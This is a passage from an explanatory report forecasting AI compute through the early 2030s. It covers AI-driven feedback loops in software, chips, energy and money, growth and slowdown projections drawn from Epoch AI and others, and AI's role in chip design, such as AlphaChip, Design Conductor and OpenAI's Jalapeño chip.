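# Forecasting AI compute and capabilities in the early 2030s when feedback loops interact

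## Which feedback loops drive AI progress, and how fast does each turn?

Progress in artificial intelligence depends on computing power, training methods and data, electricity, and the money to pay for them. Until recently, people did nearly all the work behind these inputs. AI systems now do some of it, including writing much of the code behind their own successors, and developers use the revenue from these systems to buy more chips. Both are examples of feedback loops, in which a system's output becomes an input to its own further growth.

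Most technologies arguably have feedback loops like this, and AI has had them for a long time (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026, *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*). The newer possibility is that AI will do so much of the work that human effort no longer determines how fast AI progresses.

### Compute and effective compute

Compute is the computing power used to train or run an AI system. Researchers usually measure it in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single arithmetic operations such as an addition or a multiplication. As of July 2026, the largest training run known to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, was Grok 4's, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. A person doing one operation a second would need more than a billion times the age of the universe to do that many. The capacity of installed chips is easier to state as an equivalent number of Nvidia H100s,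 a common chip. The largest known data centre in Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, has the capacity of 1.5 million H100s.

Algorithmic efficiency describes how little training compute it takes to reach a given level of capability. If the same capability takes half the compute, efficiency has doubled. The name is a bit misleading, because better training data also counts towards it and may account for most of the gain.

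Effective compute is compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency. Suppose a lab trains a model with 10^26 FLOP. A year later it has five times as much compute, which matches the growth that Epoch AI finds for frontier language models since 2020, and its researchers have found methods that need only a third of the compute for the same result. The new run uses 5 × 10^26 FLOP but achieves what would have taken 1.5 × 10^27 FLOP with the old methods, so effective compute has grown 15-fold. A second year like that makes it 225-fold, a little over two orders of magnitude (factors of ten).

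The 3 in that calculation is much less certain than the 5. Cunningham and colleagues note that the compute needed to match GPT-2, a language model from 2019, fell about 700-fold by 2026, or roughly 2.5-fold a year. *The Price of Progress* (2025) uses the cost of running models instead, and reports that the price of a given benchmark score fell 5-fold to 10-fold a year. About 3-fold of that remained after the researchers looked only at open models, to control for competition, and removed the effect of cheaper hardware. Anson Ho, writing for Epoch AI in February 2026, put the training figure much higher, at around 10-fold a year, counting the refinements that follow a model's initial training. His 80% interval ran from 2-fold to 50-fold, and he warned that his answer might change for trivial reasons. At 10-fold, the imaginary lab's effective compute grows 50-fold in a year instead of 15-fold,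 with the same chips.

Multiplying is also a problem in itself, because it assumes that a better method helps equally at every scale. Ho describes experiments in which the transformer, the design behind today's language models, beat an older design by a factor of 6.3 at 10^15 FLOP and by a factor of 26 at 3 × 10^16 FLOP. Some of the progress that seems to come from new ideas may therefore come from a few old ones that help more as training runs get bigger.

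### Once around each loop

Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Rose Hadshar and William MacAskill, distinguishes three feedback loops: software, chip technology and chip production. Energy and money form two more loops.

In the **software loop**, AI improves the algorithms, data and code used to build the next AI. In one full turn, AI systems propose a change to the training method, write the code and run the experiments. The lab then trains a new model with the change, and that model takes over the research. Training takes about three months and is the main delay. Training runs have lengthened about 1.4-fold a year since 2020, but Epoch AI calculates that runs longer than about nine months don't make economic sense. The trend would reach that limit around 2027.

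Changes to a finished model go much faster. Developers can fine-tune it or build better scaffolding, the software that gives a model tools and organises its work into steps. They can try some of these changes within a day. Forethought cites an estimate that selected changes of this kind were worth as much as 5 to 30 times more effective compute.

In the **chip technology loop**, AI improves the quality of chips, and of the machines that make them, without anyone building more factories. It does this by taking on research now done at firms like Nvidia, which designs chips, TSMC, which manufactures them, and ASML, which builds the machines that print their circuits. A turn begins when AI finds a better design. A factory adopts the design and produces the new chips in significant numbers, and developers use those chips to train stronger models, which they then apply to chip research.

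All of that takes many months, though the time varies a lot by the kind of improvement. A factory can often start printing a new Nvidia design straight away. An improvement to ASML's machines has to wait until the new machines are built and installed, and discoveries in basic materials science can take even longer to reach a chip. As a baseline, Epoch AI estimates that AI chips' performance per dollar has grown about 49% a year since 2023.

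The **chip production loop** increases the number of chips. AI and robots mine the raw materials, then build and run the chip factories. The extra chips train better AI, which designs better robots, which build more factories. A new chip factory takes years to build, so each turn takes years. Automating only a factory's final assembly would make a turn shorter than automating every machine that makes the factory's equipment.

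In the **energy loop**, AI speeds up the design and construction of power plants, grid connections and data centres, which allows more chips to run, and the added AI speeds up this work further. Forethought treats energy production as part of the wider industrial base, but it is useful to consider it separately because electricity can run short when chips don't. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) lists both grid expansion and chip fabrication among the things that could limit progress.

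The largest data centres now draw close to a gigawatt, roughly what a million American homes use, and Epoch AI estimates that one of that size takes about two years to build. Two years is therefore a reasonable estimate for one turn of this loop today, though it probably takes longer where a new power plant or transmission line has to be built first.

In the **economic loop**, more capable AI earns or attracts more money, which buys more compute, data and research. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models this loop separately from the technological ones. The loop can operate across a whole economy or within a single company, and it is plainly under way within companies. The careers charity 80,000 Hours reports in *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast* that frontier AI companies expand their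 compute about 3- to 4-fold a year while their revenues grow 4- to 5-fold.

How long revenue takes to become more compute depends on how a company gets that compute. Renting existing chips is fairly quick, while building a new data centre again takes about two years. A loop that runs through the growth of the entire economy is slower still. Outside investment still covers much of what the labs spend, which lets them buy compute before the revenue arrives, but the supply of chips limits how much they can buy. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI and Anthropic have grown their compute faster than the world total because much of the world's AI compute lies outside the top labs. As their share rises, their growth will depend increasingly on how many chips the world makes, and worldwide capital spending on AI is already approaching $1 trillion a year.

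### Which loop gets up to speed first

A loop is running at speed once AI's own contribution, rather than human effort, mainly sets its rate of improvement. This doesn't require full automation, but it takes more than AI being able to do the work. Cunningham and colleagues point out that people might keep doing a researcher's job even when AI could do it at equal cost, because adoption is slow or regulators object.

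The software loop is the closest to closing. By May 2026, Anthropic's Claude models were writing more than 80% of the code added to the company's codebase, and a typical engineer was adding eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic concedes that lines of code overstate the gain. More importantly, its staff still chose which problems to work on and which results to trust, and the company reported that Claude was still far behind skilled people at that kind of judgement.

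Forethought expects AI to automate software work first, then chip technology, then chip production. Software work is entirely virtual. AI labs also do it themselves, so they can observe it and generate whatever training data they need. Its short delays give them a strong incentive to automate it first.

Most chip research happens on computers too, but at other companies, and experts pass much of the know-how to apprentices without writing it down. The tasks are more varied, and checking whether an idea works often requires a physical experiment. Chip production also involves many kinds of manual work, from mining to running a factory, and robotics has been one of the slower areas of AI. The energy loop should come late for the same reasons. The economic loop doesn't really fit this order, because it has been running since customers began paying for AI.

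The argument for this order rests on the nature of the tasks, and nobody has measured the order directly. Incentives favor the same order, because anyone in a hurry would start with quick changes to finished models. As the easy software gains ran out, they would move on to chip designs that existing factories can make, while also looking for ways to build factories faster.

### Linear, exponential and super-exponential growth

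A feedback loop can speed up AI progress without making it explode, depending on the kind of growth it produces. Linear growth adds the same amount each year, and exponential growth multiplies the total by the same factor each year. In super-exponential growth, the percentage growth rate rises over time. Singular growth is an extreme case of super-exponential growth in which the formula reaches infinity at a finite date.

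| Year | Linear (adds 1) | Exponential (doubles) | Super-exponential (doubles, triples, quadruples ...) | Singular (infinite at year 6) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1.2 |
| 2 | 3 | 4 | 6 | 1.5 |
| 3 | 4 | 8 | 24 | 2 |
| 4 | 5 | 16 | 120 | 3 |
| 5 | 6 | 32 | 720 | 6 |
| 6 | 7 | 64 | 5,040 | no finite value |

The singular column looks the least impressive for years, and at year 4 it is still behind the linear one. But its yearly growth rate rises from 20% to 25%, 33%, 50% and then 100%. Someone who looked only at the levels for the first three years would have missed the coming acceleration.

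One equation can produce most of these patterns, as the philosopher Toby Ord explains in Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026). Let A stand for the capability of AI, and let its speed of improvement be proportional to A raised to some power p:

dA/dt = k × A^p

If p is 0, A does not affect its own growth, which is linear. If p is 1, growth is exponential. If p is above 1, growth is singular (the last column of the table has p = 2 and k = 1/6). Ord's contribution is to show that super-exponential growth need not be singular, and that singular growth also requires the time for each trip around the loop to shrink towards zero. Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects a real quantity to reach infinity. Something outside the model must take over before the date in the formula.

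### Good's argument and the three intelligence explosions

The idea that AI might take off in this way goes back to the statistician I. J. Good. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), he imagined a machine that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one such activity, so this machine could design a better one, which could do the same. Good thought an "intelligence explosion" would "unquestionably" follow. Cunningham and colleagues disagree that it is certain. Each improvement may be harder to find than the last, or the work may stall for lack of something that intelligence can't supply quickly, such as chips. An explosion depends on AI's research ability growing fast enough to overcome these obstacles.

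Good had one loop in mind. Forethought describes three types of explosion, according to how many loops it takes:

- In a software intelligence explosion, better software alone is enough. It could happen the most suddenly, and might run its course before a chip factory begun on the same day had printed anything.
- An AI-technology intelligence explosion also needs AI to improve chip technology, though no robots have to build anything.
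- A full-stack intelligence explosion needs chip production as well. It would start the most gradually.

Software keeps improving when the other loops start, so the loops add to one another. If the software loop is too weak to cause an explosion by itself, a combination of loops could still cause one, though later and more slowly.

Feedback loops that improve hardware as well as software have more room to grow. Forethought guesses that software alone could raise effective compute by about 12 orders of magnitude before it hits physical limits. Five of those come from assuming that the first AI to match top human experts takes 10^29 FLOP to train, compared with perhaps 10^24 for a human's lifetime of learning. The other seven are a guess, which Forethought considers very uncertain, about how far software could surpass the brain. Better chips might add 6 orders of magnitude and more chips another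 5, using only energy captured on Earth.

The countries involved would also depend on the type of explosion. A software explosion would most likely begin in the United States, where most AI chips are. An AI-technology explosion would also involve Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands, which hold key parts of the chip supply chain. A full-stack explosion would favour countries that can build industry fast, such as China and the Gulf states.

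People who have studied these loops disagree over which matters most, and 80,000 Hours sorts them into two camps. The first, which includes many mathematicians, philosophers and computer scientists, thinks the software loop matters most and expects steady progress followed by an explosion lasting 3 to 12 months. The second, mostly economists, expects little from software alone and a lot from chips and robots, with progress accelerating over 5 to 20 years.

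## How much computing power will AI have in the early 2030s?

Whichever feedback loop matters most, AI in the early 2030s will have to run on the chips that exist by then. Forecasters usually estimate that number by extending a recent growth rate, but they have several to choose from. The compute of some leading companies has grown faster than the world's stock of AI chips, and for most of the past decade the compute used in the largest training runs grew slightly faster still. A company can outgrow the world total by taking a larger share of it, and a training run can outgrow its company in the same way. Neither can do so indefinitely, because a share can't exceed 100%.

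### The world's stock of AI chips

By the end of 2025, chipmakers had sold AI chips equivalent to about 20 million H100s, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). Perhaps 12 to 16 million of those were running, if a chip takes three to six months to get from the seller into a working data centre.

*Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* (Emberson) finds that total capacity has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. Five years at that rate would multiply capacity by 3.3^5, or about 390. If capacity only doubled each year, it would grow 32-fold over the same period, about a twelfth as much.

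Growth of 3.3-fold a year is probably too fast to project forwards, because the period since 2022 includes the rush for chips that followed ChatGPT. *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (You, October 2026) looks instead at the computing power of the chips sold each quarter, which has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly 6-fold in 2023. If sales keep growing 2.5-fold a year, growth in the total stock will approach that rate. Epoch AI sees some evidence of a further slowdown, but it isn't statistically significant and might only be a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips.

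Electricity use offers a rough check on these rates. By January 2026, Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* had counted chips that would draw over 10 gigawatts (GW) at full load. Data centres typically draw about twice as much power as their chips, which brings the total to about 20 GW. Each year, chips have done about 1.28 times as much work per watt as the year before, which compounds to 3.4 times over five years. Dividing each rise in compute by 3.4 gives the rise in power.

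| Growth per year | Rise in five years | Stock at end of 2030 (H100 equivalents) | Power at full load |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | 32-fold | 640 million | about 190 GW |
| 2.5-fold | 98-fold | 2 billion | about 570 GW |
| 3.3-fold | 391-fold | 7.8 billion | about 2,300 GW |

The whole world uses about 2,600 GW of electricity on average, so 3.3-fold growth can't last until 2030 unless chip efficiency improves much faster than it has so far. Even 2.5-fold growth would require more power than the United States generates on average today, so it isn't a cautious projection.

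Official forecasts of electricity demand are lower. The International Energy Agency's *Energy and AI* (2025) estimated that all data centres used about 415 terawatt-hours (TWh) in 2024 and projected about 945 TWh for 2030, a rise in average power from 47 to 108 GW. If AI took all of the increase and its chips ran at somewhat over half of full load, AI compute would slightly less than double each year. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory estimated in 2024 that US data centres' annual electricity use would rise from 176 TWh in 2023 to between 325 and 580 TWh in 2028. Chip sales can't keep growing at their current rate for long without pushing electricity demand above these forecasts.

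### The leading companies

OpenAI ended 2025 with 1.9 GW of data-centre capacity, up from 0.6 GW a year earlier and 0.2 GW the year before that. Epoch AI converts the 1.9 GW to about 1.7 million H100 equivalents. Because newer chips do more per watt, tripling the power each year gave OpenAI about four times the compute. An internal OpenAI memo put Anthropic at 1.4 GW.

Some outside forecasters expect each company to have 5 to 6 GW by the end of 2026. OpenAI's internal forecast for 2027 is a "low double-digit" number of gigawatts. If that means 12 GW by the end of 2027, its power capacity would have grown 2.5-fold a year since 2025, slightly slower than before.

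Spending on compute has grown just as fast. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* (You) reports that Anthropic paid almost $10 billion for computing power and infrastructure from July to September 2026. In all of 2023, it spent $433 million. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, testified that the company would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, triple the previous year's amount. Anthropic seems to expect to spend much more. *AI* (Parekh, 2026) mentions that the company's draft stock-market filing includes a compute bill of $750 billion, which would take Anthropic almost 19 years to pay at its current rate of spending.

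Together the two companies had perhaps 15% to 20% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. If they started with 20% and quadrupled their compute each year while the world total tripled, their share would double in about two and a half years and reach around 80% within five.

### The factors behind a training run

The compute in a training run is the product of four things:

compute = money spent on chips × performance per dollar × share of the chips given to the run × length of the run

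Growth rates multiply in the same way, so a forecaster can extend each one separately. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* (2025) finds that the cost of the hardware in the leading AI clusters has risen about 1.9-fold a year. Estimates over a longer period put growth in performance per dollar at about 1.3- to 1.4-fold a year. Epoch AI finds 49% a year since 2023, but performance per dollar barely improved until mid-2024, then nearly doubled as Nvidia's Blackwell chips took over. Extending only the growth since mid-2024 would give a far too optimistic forecast.

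Training runs have been getting longer by a factor of 1.4 a year. Multiplying this by 1.9 and 1.35 gives 3.6, somewhat less than the 4- to 5-fold annual growth in training compute that Epoch AI measures. The rest would have to come from giving each run a larger share of the chips or from using the chips more efficiently, for instance by calculating with 8-bit instead of 16-bit numbers. These estimates come from different datasets, so the exact size of the gap doesn't mean much.

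Of the four factors, length has the clearest limit. Suppose a lab wants a finished model on a particular date, and has to use whatever chips and methods it has when the run begins. An earlier start means a longer run with worse technology. If technology improves at a continuous rate g, then a run of length T achieves something proportional to

T × e^(−gT)

This is largest when T = 1/g. With algorithms improving 3-fold a year and hardware 1.35-fold, g is ln 3 + ln 1.35, or about 1.4 per year, so the best length is about 8.6 months (0.72 years). This matches Epoch AI's limit of about nine months. The uncertainty range is 6 to 14 months, and runs might reach the limit at any time from August 2025 to September 2029.

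If algorithms improve 10-fold a year, as Ho estimated, the formula implies that the best length for a training run falls to under five months. Faster software progress would make long runs less worthwhile because each one would be out of date sooner.

Longer training runs account for about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018. If runs stop getting longer and nothing else changes, 5-fold growth becomes about 3.6-fold. Labs could make up the difference by using more chips at once. Runs may already have stopped getting longer, since *AI in 2030* cites reports that leading runs have settled at around two months.

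### Epoch AI's projections for 2030

In 2024, Epoch AI examined whether training compute could keep growing 4-fold a year until 2030. It estimated how much of each scarce input a single developer might get, and then the largest training run those inputs would allow.

| Constraint | Supply for one developer in 2030 | Largest training run (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| Power | 2 to 45 GW, spread over US data centres | 2 × 10^28 to 2 × 10^30 |
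| Chips | 20 to 400 million H100 equivalents | 10^29 to 5 × 10^30 |
| Data | 400 trillion to 20 quadrillion tokens | 6 × 10^28 to 2 × 10^32 |
| Latency | no fixed supply | 3 × 10^30 to 10^32 |

Tokens are the pieces of text or other data that a model processes. Latency limits training speed because some steps have to happen one after another. Beyond a certain point, extra chips therefore don't make the run finish sooner.

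Epoch AI concluded that training runs of about 2 × 10^29 FLOP, some 10,000 times GPT-4's training compute, would probably be feasible by 2030. Electric power would most likely run short first. The estimate assumed that developers would choose to spend hundreds of billions of dollars, and Epoch AI left open whether they would.

*AI in 2030*, which Google DeepMind commissioned, extends the trend to about 10^29 FLOP in 2030. The cluster for such a run would cost around $200 billion, but each model would account for only a few billion of that, because the chips would also be used for other work. AI companies' revenues had been growing 2- to 3-fold a year. If that growth continued, they would reach hundreds of billions of dollars by 2030. In Epoch AI's rough economic model, doubling output in a tenth of the tasks that people can do remotely would raise GDP by 1% to 2%.

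Investors might still have to wait a long time for revenue to match their spending. Online sales took about a decade to match what companies had invested in information technology in 1999. Epoch AI considered investment the largest uncertainty in its forecast. So far, AI revenue has far exceeded what the forecast required. Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026.

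Training runs can't keep outgrowing the stock of chips far into the 2030s. Epoch AI expected the total stock of leading chips to grow 2.3-fold a year, about half as fast as the compute used in the largest training runs. It didn't see this as a problem, because a leading run used only about 2.5% of the world's installed capacity. But if runs stay the same length and their compute grows 4-fold a year, that share reaches 40% after five years. At 5-fold growth, it would pass 100%. Chip sales have since grown slightly faster than Epoch AI assumed, so runs would reach this limit somewhat later.

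On the current trend, the largest run in 2030 would need about 10 GW of power, more than almost any single power plant can supply. The 2024 report estimated only 6 GW for a run twice as large, mostly because it assumed that runs would become three times longer, which spreads the same work over more days. Without that assumption, its estimate would have been about 17 GW, or 8 GW for a run half as large (10^29 FLOP).

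Developers could get round local shortages by spreading a run over several sites, and could add off-grid power from gas generators or from solar panels with batteries. Epoch AI thought the largest runs should reach at least several gigawatts. It also estimated that AI as a whole would use about 1.2% of the world's electricity in 2030, an average of 36 GW. That estimate already seems too low, because by July 2026 Epoch AI's *AI data centers* described AI as drawing "tens of gigawatts".

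Data is the constraint people disagree about most. The stock of public human-written text is somewhere between 10^14 and 10^15 tokens, and leading training runs could use all of it before 2030. Images, video and audio might expand the stock 10-fold or more. Models can also generate their own training data, especially for problems whose answers a program can check. DeepSeek R1, a Chinese model, began its reasoning training with perhaps tens of millions of tokens from humans and generated trillions.

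*Slowdown After 2028*, a 2025 post on the forum LessWrong, is less optimistic. Many current models activate only a small part of their network for each token, which saves compute but can require about six times as much data for each active part. A run of 4 × 10^27 FLOP might need 400 trillion tokens, and labs can repeat the same text only about five times before the benefit starts to fall. The post also questions whether training on checkable problems teaches a model much that it couldn't already do. Text shortages seem likely to change what labs train on, but they don't obviously limit how much compute labs can use.

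### Where the trend stands in late 2026

Training runs now appear to be behind the trend of 4- to 5-fold growth a year. In July 2026, the largest run that Epoch AI knew of was still Grok 4, which was a year old. According to figures from *The New York Times* that Parekh cites, OpenAI used nearly 10^27 calculations to train GPT-6 Astra in 2026. That is about 45 times as many as Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4, so OpenAI's largest published runs have grown roughly 3-fold a year. If they had kept up with the trend, they would be several times larger by now.

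Part of the explanation is that OpenAI changed what it used its compute for. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* describes how each earlier GPT model was about 100 times larger than the one before. Continuing that pattern would have required 10^27 FLOP for GPT-5's initial training alone, and OpenAI did not continue it. Companies also need compute for experiments and for running their models, and Sevilla's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (May 2026) finds that demand for running models seems to be growing much faster than the supply.

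That doesn't rule out the older projection. Training compute would have to grow 3.8-fold a year from 10^27 FLOP in 2026 to reach 2 × 10^29 in 2030, or 3.2-fold a year to reach 10^29. The evidence is also incomplete, since labs rarely publish their training compute and may have larger unreleased models.

Raw compute is becoming a worse measure of what AI chips can do. Li estimates in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that the world's capacity to run AI agents rose 4.6-fold while its raw computing power rose 2.6-fold. A forecast based on chip counts alone would therefore underestimate how many AI workers the chips of 2031 could support.

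### The case for a slowdown around 2028 to 2032

Epoch AI's argument about lead times, the delay between planning a project and having a product, starts from the fact that nobody knows what a cluster a thousand times larger would earn. Investors are therefore likely to pay for perhaps a 10-fold increase, wait to see how the resulting products sell, and then decide whether to fund the next increase.

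Larger clusters take longer to acquire. A lab can rent a modest amount of compute almost at once and buy tens of thousands of chips in about half a year. A data centre costing a few billion dollars takes one to two years. A cluster costing around $300 billion would require new chip factories, which take four to five years. Each 10-fold increase in cluster size adds about a year to the wait. OpenAI's compute was worth over $15 billion in 2025 and was growing 2.2-fold a year, which would make it a trillion-dollar cluster around 2030. The longer waits would delay this to about 2035.

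Epoch AI gives several reasons why the delay could be shorter. xAI built its Colossus data centre in 122 days, when a project of that size normally takes up to two years. Companies can apply for permits before they have the money, and a willing government could speed things up a lot. A lab could also keep its training runs growing for another year or two by giving them a larger share of its chips.

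A stronger reply is that companies haven't been waiting for returns before they expand. OpenAI tripled its compute spending in 2026 without first seeing what its 2025 data centres would earn over their lifetime. Epoch AI finds that the record for the largest single data centre has grown 3.3-fold a year since August 2024. In June 2026 it expected the record to stall from that summer until the second half of 2027, then return to the trend around the start of 2028, when Meta plans to have 3.7 million H100 equivalents at its Hyperion site. However, plans like these are delayed more often than they finish early, and a slowdown that begins with chip factories wouldn't show up until later.

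The argument from money is harder to answer.

 

AI capital spending is nearly $1 trillion a year, already close to 1% of world output. The large cloud companies have been raising their spending by about 70% a year. With performance per dollar improving 49% each year, new capacity grows 2.5-fold annually, which matches what You measured. But if spending kept growing at 70% a year, it would pass $8 trillion in 2030 and exceed today's entire world output by 2035. The economist Basil Halperin calls this "running out of GDP".

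Funding could become strained well before then. In June 2026, Epoch AI projected that capital spending at Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle would exceed the cash from their operations in the third quarter of 2026. After that, they would have to borrow, raise money from investors or use up savings. Once OpenAI and Anthropic can no longer grow by taking a larger share of the world's chips, sustaining 4-fold growth would require worldwide spending to more than double every year. Epoch AI thinks this would be feasible only if AI had begun to speed up economic growth dramatically.

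*Slowdown After 2028* estimates how fast AI computing power would grow if spending stopped rising. Between 2022 and 2026, the computing power of the leading training systems grew about 3.55-fold a year, while their cost grew 2.35-fold. Continuing that trend would require a $140 billion system in 2028, which the post considers just about plausible, and a $770 billion system in 2030, which it considers implausible unless AI has become far more useful by then. With flat spending, computing power would grow only as fast as performance per dollar, about 1.4-fold a year. Repeating the 2,000-fold growth of 2022 to 2028 would then take another 22 years, until about 2050.

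Several commenters thought this too pessimistic. One said that Nvidia's profit margins are very high and that competition could cut the cost of a data centre by 30% to 60%. The post's author replied that this would happen only once and would save less than three of the 22 years. Another commenter based the estimate on chip supply instead of spending. If factories made 1.3 times as many chips each year, and each chip's performance improved 1.2-fold a year, compute would grow 1.56-fold a year, and the same 2,000-fold growth would take about 17 years. Using Epoch AI's newer figure of 49% a year for performance per dollar gives 19 years. These corrections shorten the slowdown, but growth would still be far below today's rate under any of them.

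Even if spending stopped growing, the stock of chips would still grow, because companies would be adding a trillion dollars' worth or more each year, and the chips would keep improving. The arguments that there would be no slowdown at all depend on AI itself either earning enough to justify the spending or making chips and power plants much quicker to build.

### Projections beyond 2030

Few projections of AI compute go past 2030. *AI in 2030* stops there, OpenAI's forecast covers 2027, and Epoch AI's record of planned data centres is reliable only until 2028. The lead-time estimate reaches 2035 but covers only the value of one company's chips. *Slowdown After 2028* reaches 2050 by assuming that spending stays flat. The International Energy Agency's 2025 report has scenarios for 2035 in which all data centres use about 700 to 1,700 TWh of electricity, with about 1,200 TWh in its main case.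 Even the highest scenario averages only 194 GW, which would be hard to reconcile with even five more years of growth in chip sales at the current rate.

Suppose the largest training run in 2030 uses 10^29 FLOP. If spending then stays flat and only performance per dollar improves, the largest run in 2035 would use 5 to 7 times as much. If the past trend of 4-fold annual growth continued, it would use about 1,000 times as much, or 10^32 FLOP. That is at the top of Epoch AI's range for the latency limit, so labs would probably need faster networks or new training methods in addition to more money and chips. Most of the gap between the two cases, about two orders of magnitude, depends on how much AI has changed the economy by then.

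## When could AI speed up the supply of chips and electricity?

AI already helps engineers design chips, and it probably saves them months. It has done much less to speed up construction of chip factories and power supplies, which takes years. A chip factory usually takes four to five years to build, so one begun in December 2026 would open between late 2030 and late 2031. If AI halved that time, companies would still have to start building by about 2030 for the extra chips to arrive in 2032.

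### Designing chips with AI

AlphaChip, a system from Google's DeepMind lab, was an early example of the chip technology loop. It used reinforcement learning (trial and error guided by a score) to decide where a chip's components should go. In 2024, Google DeepMind's *How AlphaChip transformed computer chip design* reported that Google had used AlphaChip's layouts in the last three generations of the TPU, its own AI chip.

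Not everyone accepted Google's account of how good these layouts were. Moshe Vardi, a computer scientist at Rice University, told the magazine *Communications of the ACM* that outside researchers had been unable to verify the claims, and that Google could have published evidence from public benchmarks. AlphaChip's creators replied in *That Chip Has Sailed* (2024) that Google had used the system for a larger share of the blocks in each new TPU, and that its lead over human experts had grown. Google is unlikely to have kept expanding its use of a bad tool, but outsiders can't tell from this how large the benefit was. Investors seem convinced. Ricursive Intelligence, a company founded by AlphaChip's co-creators, raised $300 million at a $4 billion valuation, according to its law firm, Latham & Watkins (2026).

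Layout is only one step in designing a chip. Engineers first choose an architecture, then write code that specifies what the circuit does on every clock cycle, and test that code at length before a factory makes anything. The whole process usually costs over $400 million and takes teams of hundreds of people 18 to 36 months, according to *Design Conductor 2.0* (Krishna, Krishna and Chin, 2026).

Agents built on language models can now attempt most of these steps. Krishna, Krishna and Chin's *Design Conductor* (2026), an earlier paper by the same team at the company Verkor, describes an agent that turned a 219-word list of requirements into the full layout of a simple processor in 12 hours. The processor was roughly as fast as a 2011 Intel Celeron. With newer models and a redesigned system, the agent then spent 80 hours designing VerTQ, an accelerator for part of the work of running a language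 model. The agent started from little more than a paper about the algorithm, some existing software and a page of instructions.

VerTQ is still a long way from a commercial AI chip. Verkor fitted the design to an FPGA, a chip whose circuits can be reconfigured after manufacture, but did not have the design manufactured as a separate chip. The agent had too few simulation servers to test a complete language model on more than 64 tokens of context. VerTQ would also cover only 5.7 square millimetres, whereas a leading AI chip is about as large as a lithography machine can print in one exposure.

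Chip companies can already buy AI agents for chip design from Cadence, Synopsys and Siemens, the main suppliers of chip-design software. *The state of agentic AI in chip design tools in 2026* (Downing, 2026) finds that the suppliers' claims about the agents' autonomy vary and that the agents still depend on older tools. The survey *Large Language Models for AI Infrastructure* (2026) mentions that AlphaEvolve, Google's coding agent, simplified one of the TPU's arithmetic circuits, but concludes that researchers have rarely evaluated such methods on AI chips.

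*AIChipBench* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026), one such evaluation published the same month, suggests that the hard part is finding out whether a design works. A developer can patch faulty software, but a faulty chip may need a new set of masks (the stencils used to print its circuits), which costs more than $30 million for the newest processes. The evaluation had four leading coding agents make 9,136 attempts to build or speed up small language-model accelerators. The paper describes how easily an error can go unnoticed. For example, if one part of a chip is busy for a few cycles, another part may save the same result twice. The chip still produces the right word at that step and only goes wrong several steps later, when it reads the extra entry.

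Wang and colleagues took 69 designs that had passed every test, including tests the agents had never seen, and checked them again on new inputs and conditions; 45 failed. When the researchers asked agents to speed up a working design, more than a third of the attempts ended without a correct design.

The agents' success rate was 25 to 47 percentage points higher when the test report showed where the chip's stored data first went wrong than when it showed only wrong outputs. With the more detailed report, the agent time needed for each accepted design fell from 13.4 hours to 6.5. Some of the agents' weakness therefore comes from the test tools, which engineers can improve without waiting for stronger models. The tools are also slow. A full round of checks on a fairly small design took 162 minutes, so an agent with a 12-hour limit could run fewer than five. At Verkor, the main bottleneck was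 the time people needed to review the agent's work.

### From a finished design to a supply of chips

The most informative case so far is Jalapeño, an OpenAI chip for running language models. OpenAI (2026) announced in June that it and Broadcom had taken nine months to get the chip from initial design to tape-out, when the finished design goes to the factory. OpenAI believes this is the fastest development of any advanced chip of its type.

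How much of that speed came from AI is unclear. Tom's Hardware's *Broadcom and OpenAI unveil custom-built Jalapeño inference processor* gives the usual time as one and a half to two years, but notes that Broadcom also saves time by reusing circuits from other customers' chips. Shan, Xie and Nanos (2026), in *OpenAI Jalapeño*, count from mid-2024, when OpenAI began hiring the team, and get about 16 months. They still consider that extremely fast, and credit money and a strong team as well as AI.

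According to OpenAI's *Jalapeño’s first results show industry-leading speed and efficiency in AI inference* (2026), the AI explored possible implementations, shortened the cycle of designing and testing, and improved the arithmetic circuits. Shan and colleagues report OpenAI's claim that AI shrank one type of circuit by 8% and another by 10%. If the whole chip had shrunk by 10%, about 11% more circuitry would have fitted into the same area. That would be useful, but AI chips' performance per dollar has been growing about 49% a year. AI doesn't yet seem to be the main cause of that growth, so the feedback loop is not yet fast.

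Finishing designs sooner may be worth more than shrinking them, because a company can then release new chips more often. But even for Jalapeño, design was not the longest stage. Tape-out was in November 2025, and the first chips were in the lab about six months later. OpenAI plans to start deploying them by the end of 2026, and most of the output is due around the end of 2027. If AI had finished the design overnight, it would have saved 9 to 16 months of a project lasting about three years.

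The remaining two years are spent making samples, correcting the design, testing, writing software and increasing production. AI can help with some of this. OpenAI's team used its Codex coding agent to get three models running well on the Jalapeño chip within two months. The models came from other developers or from OpenAI's own open releases. For selected parts of one model, the AI's code ran 1.5 to 1.8 times as fast as code by human experts. By August, a revised version of the chip with about 25% better performance per watt was already in the factory.

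For the loop to run quickly, AI would also have to take over much of the research at TSMC and ASML. *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) finds that past returns to hardware research were high, so there is probably a lot to gain. But researchers have to test new manufacturing methods on real silicon, and chipmakers may then have to wait for ASML to build and install new lithography machines.

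### Building more chip factories

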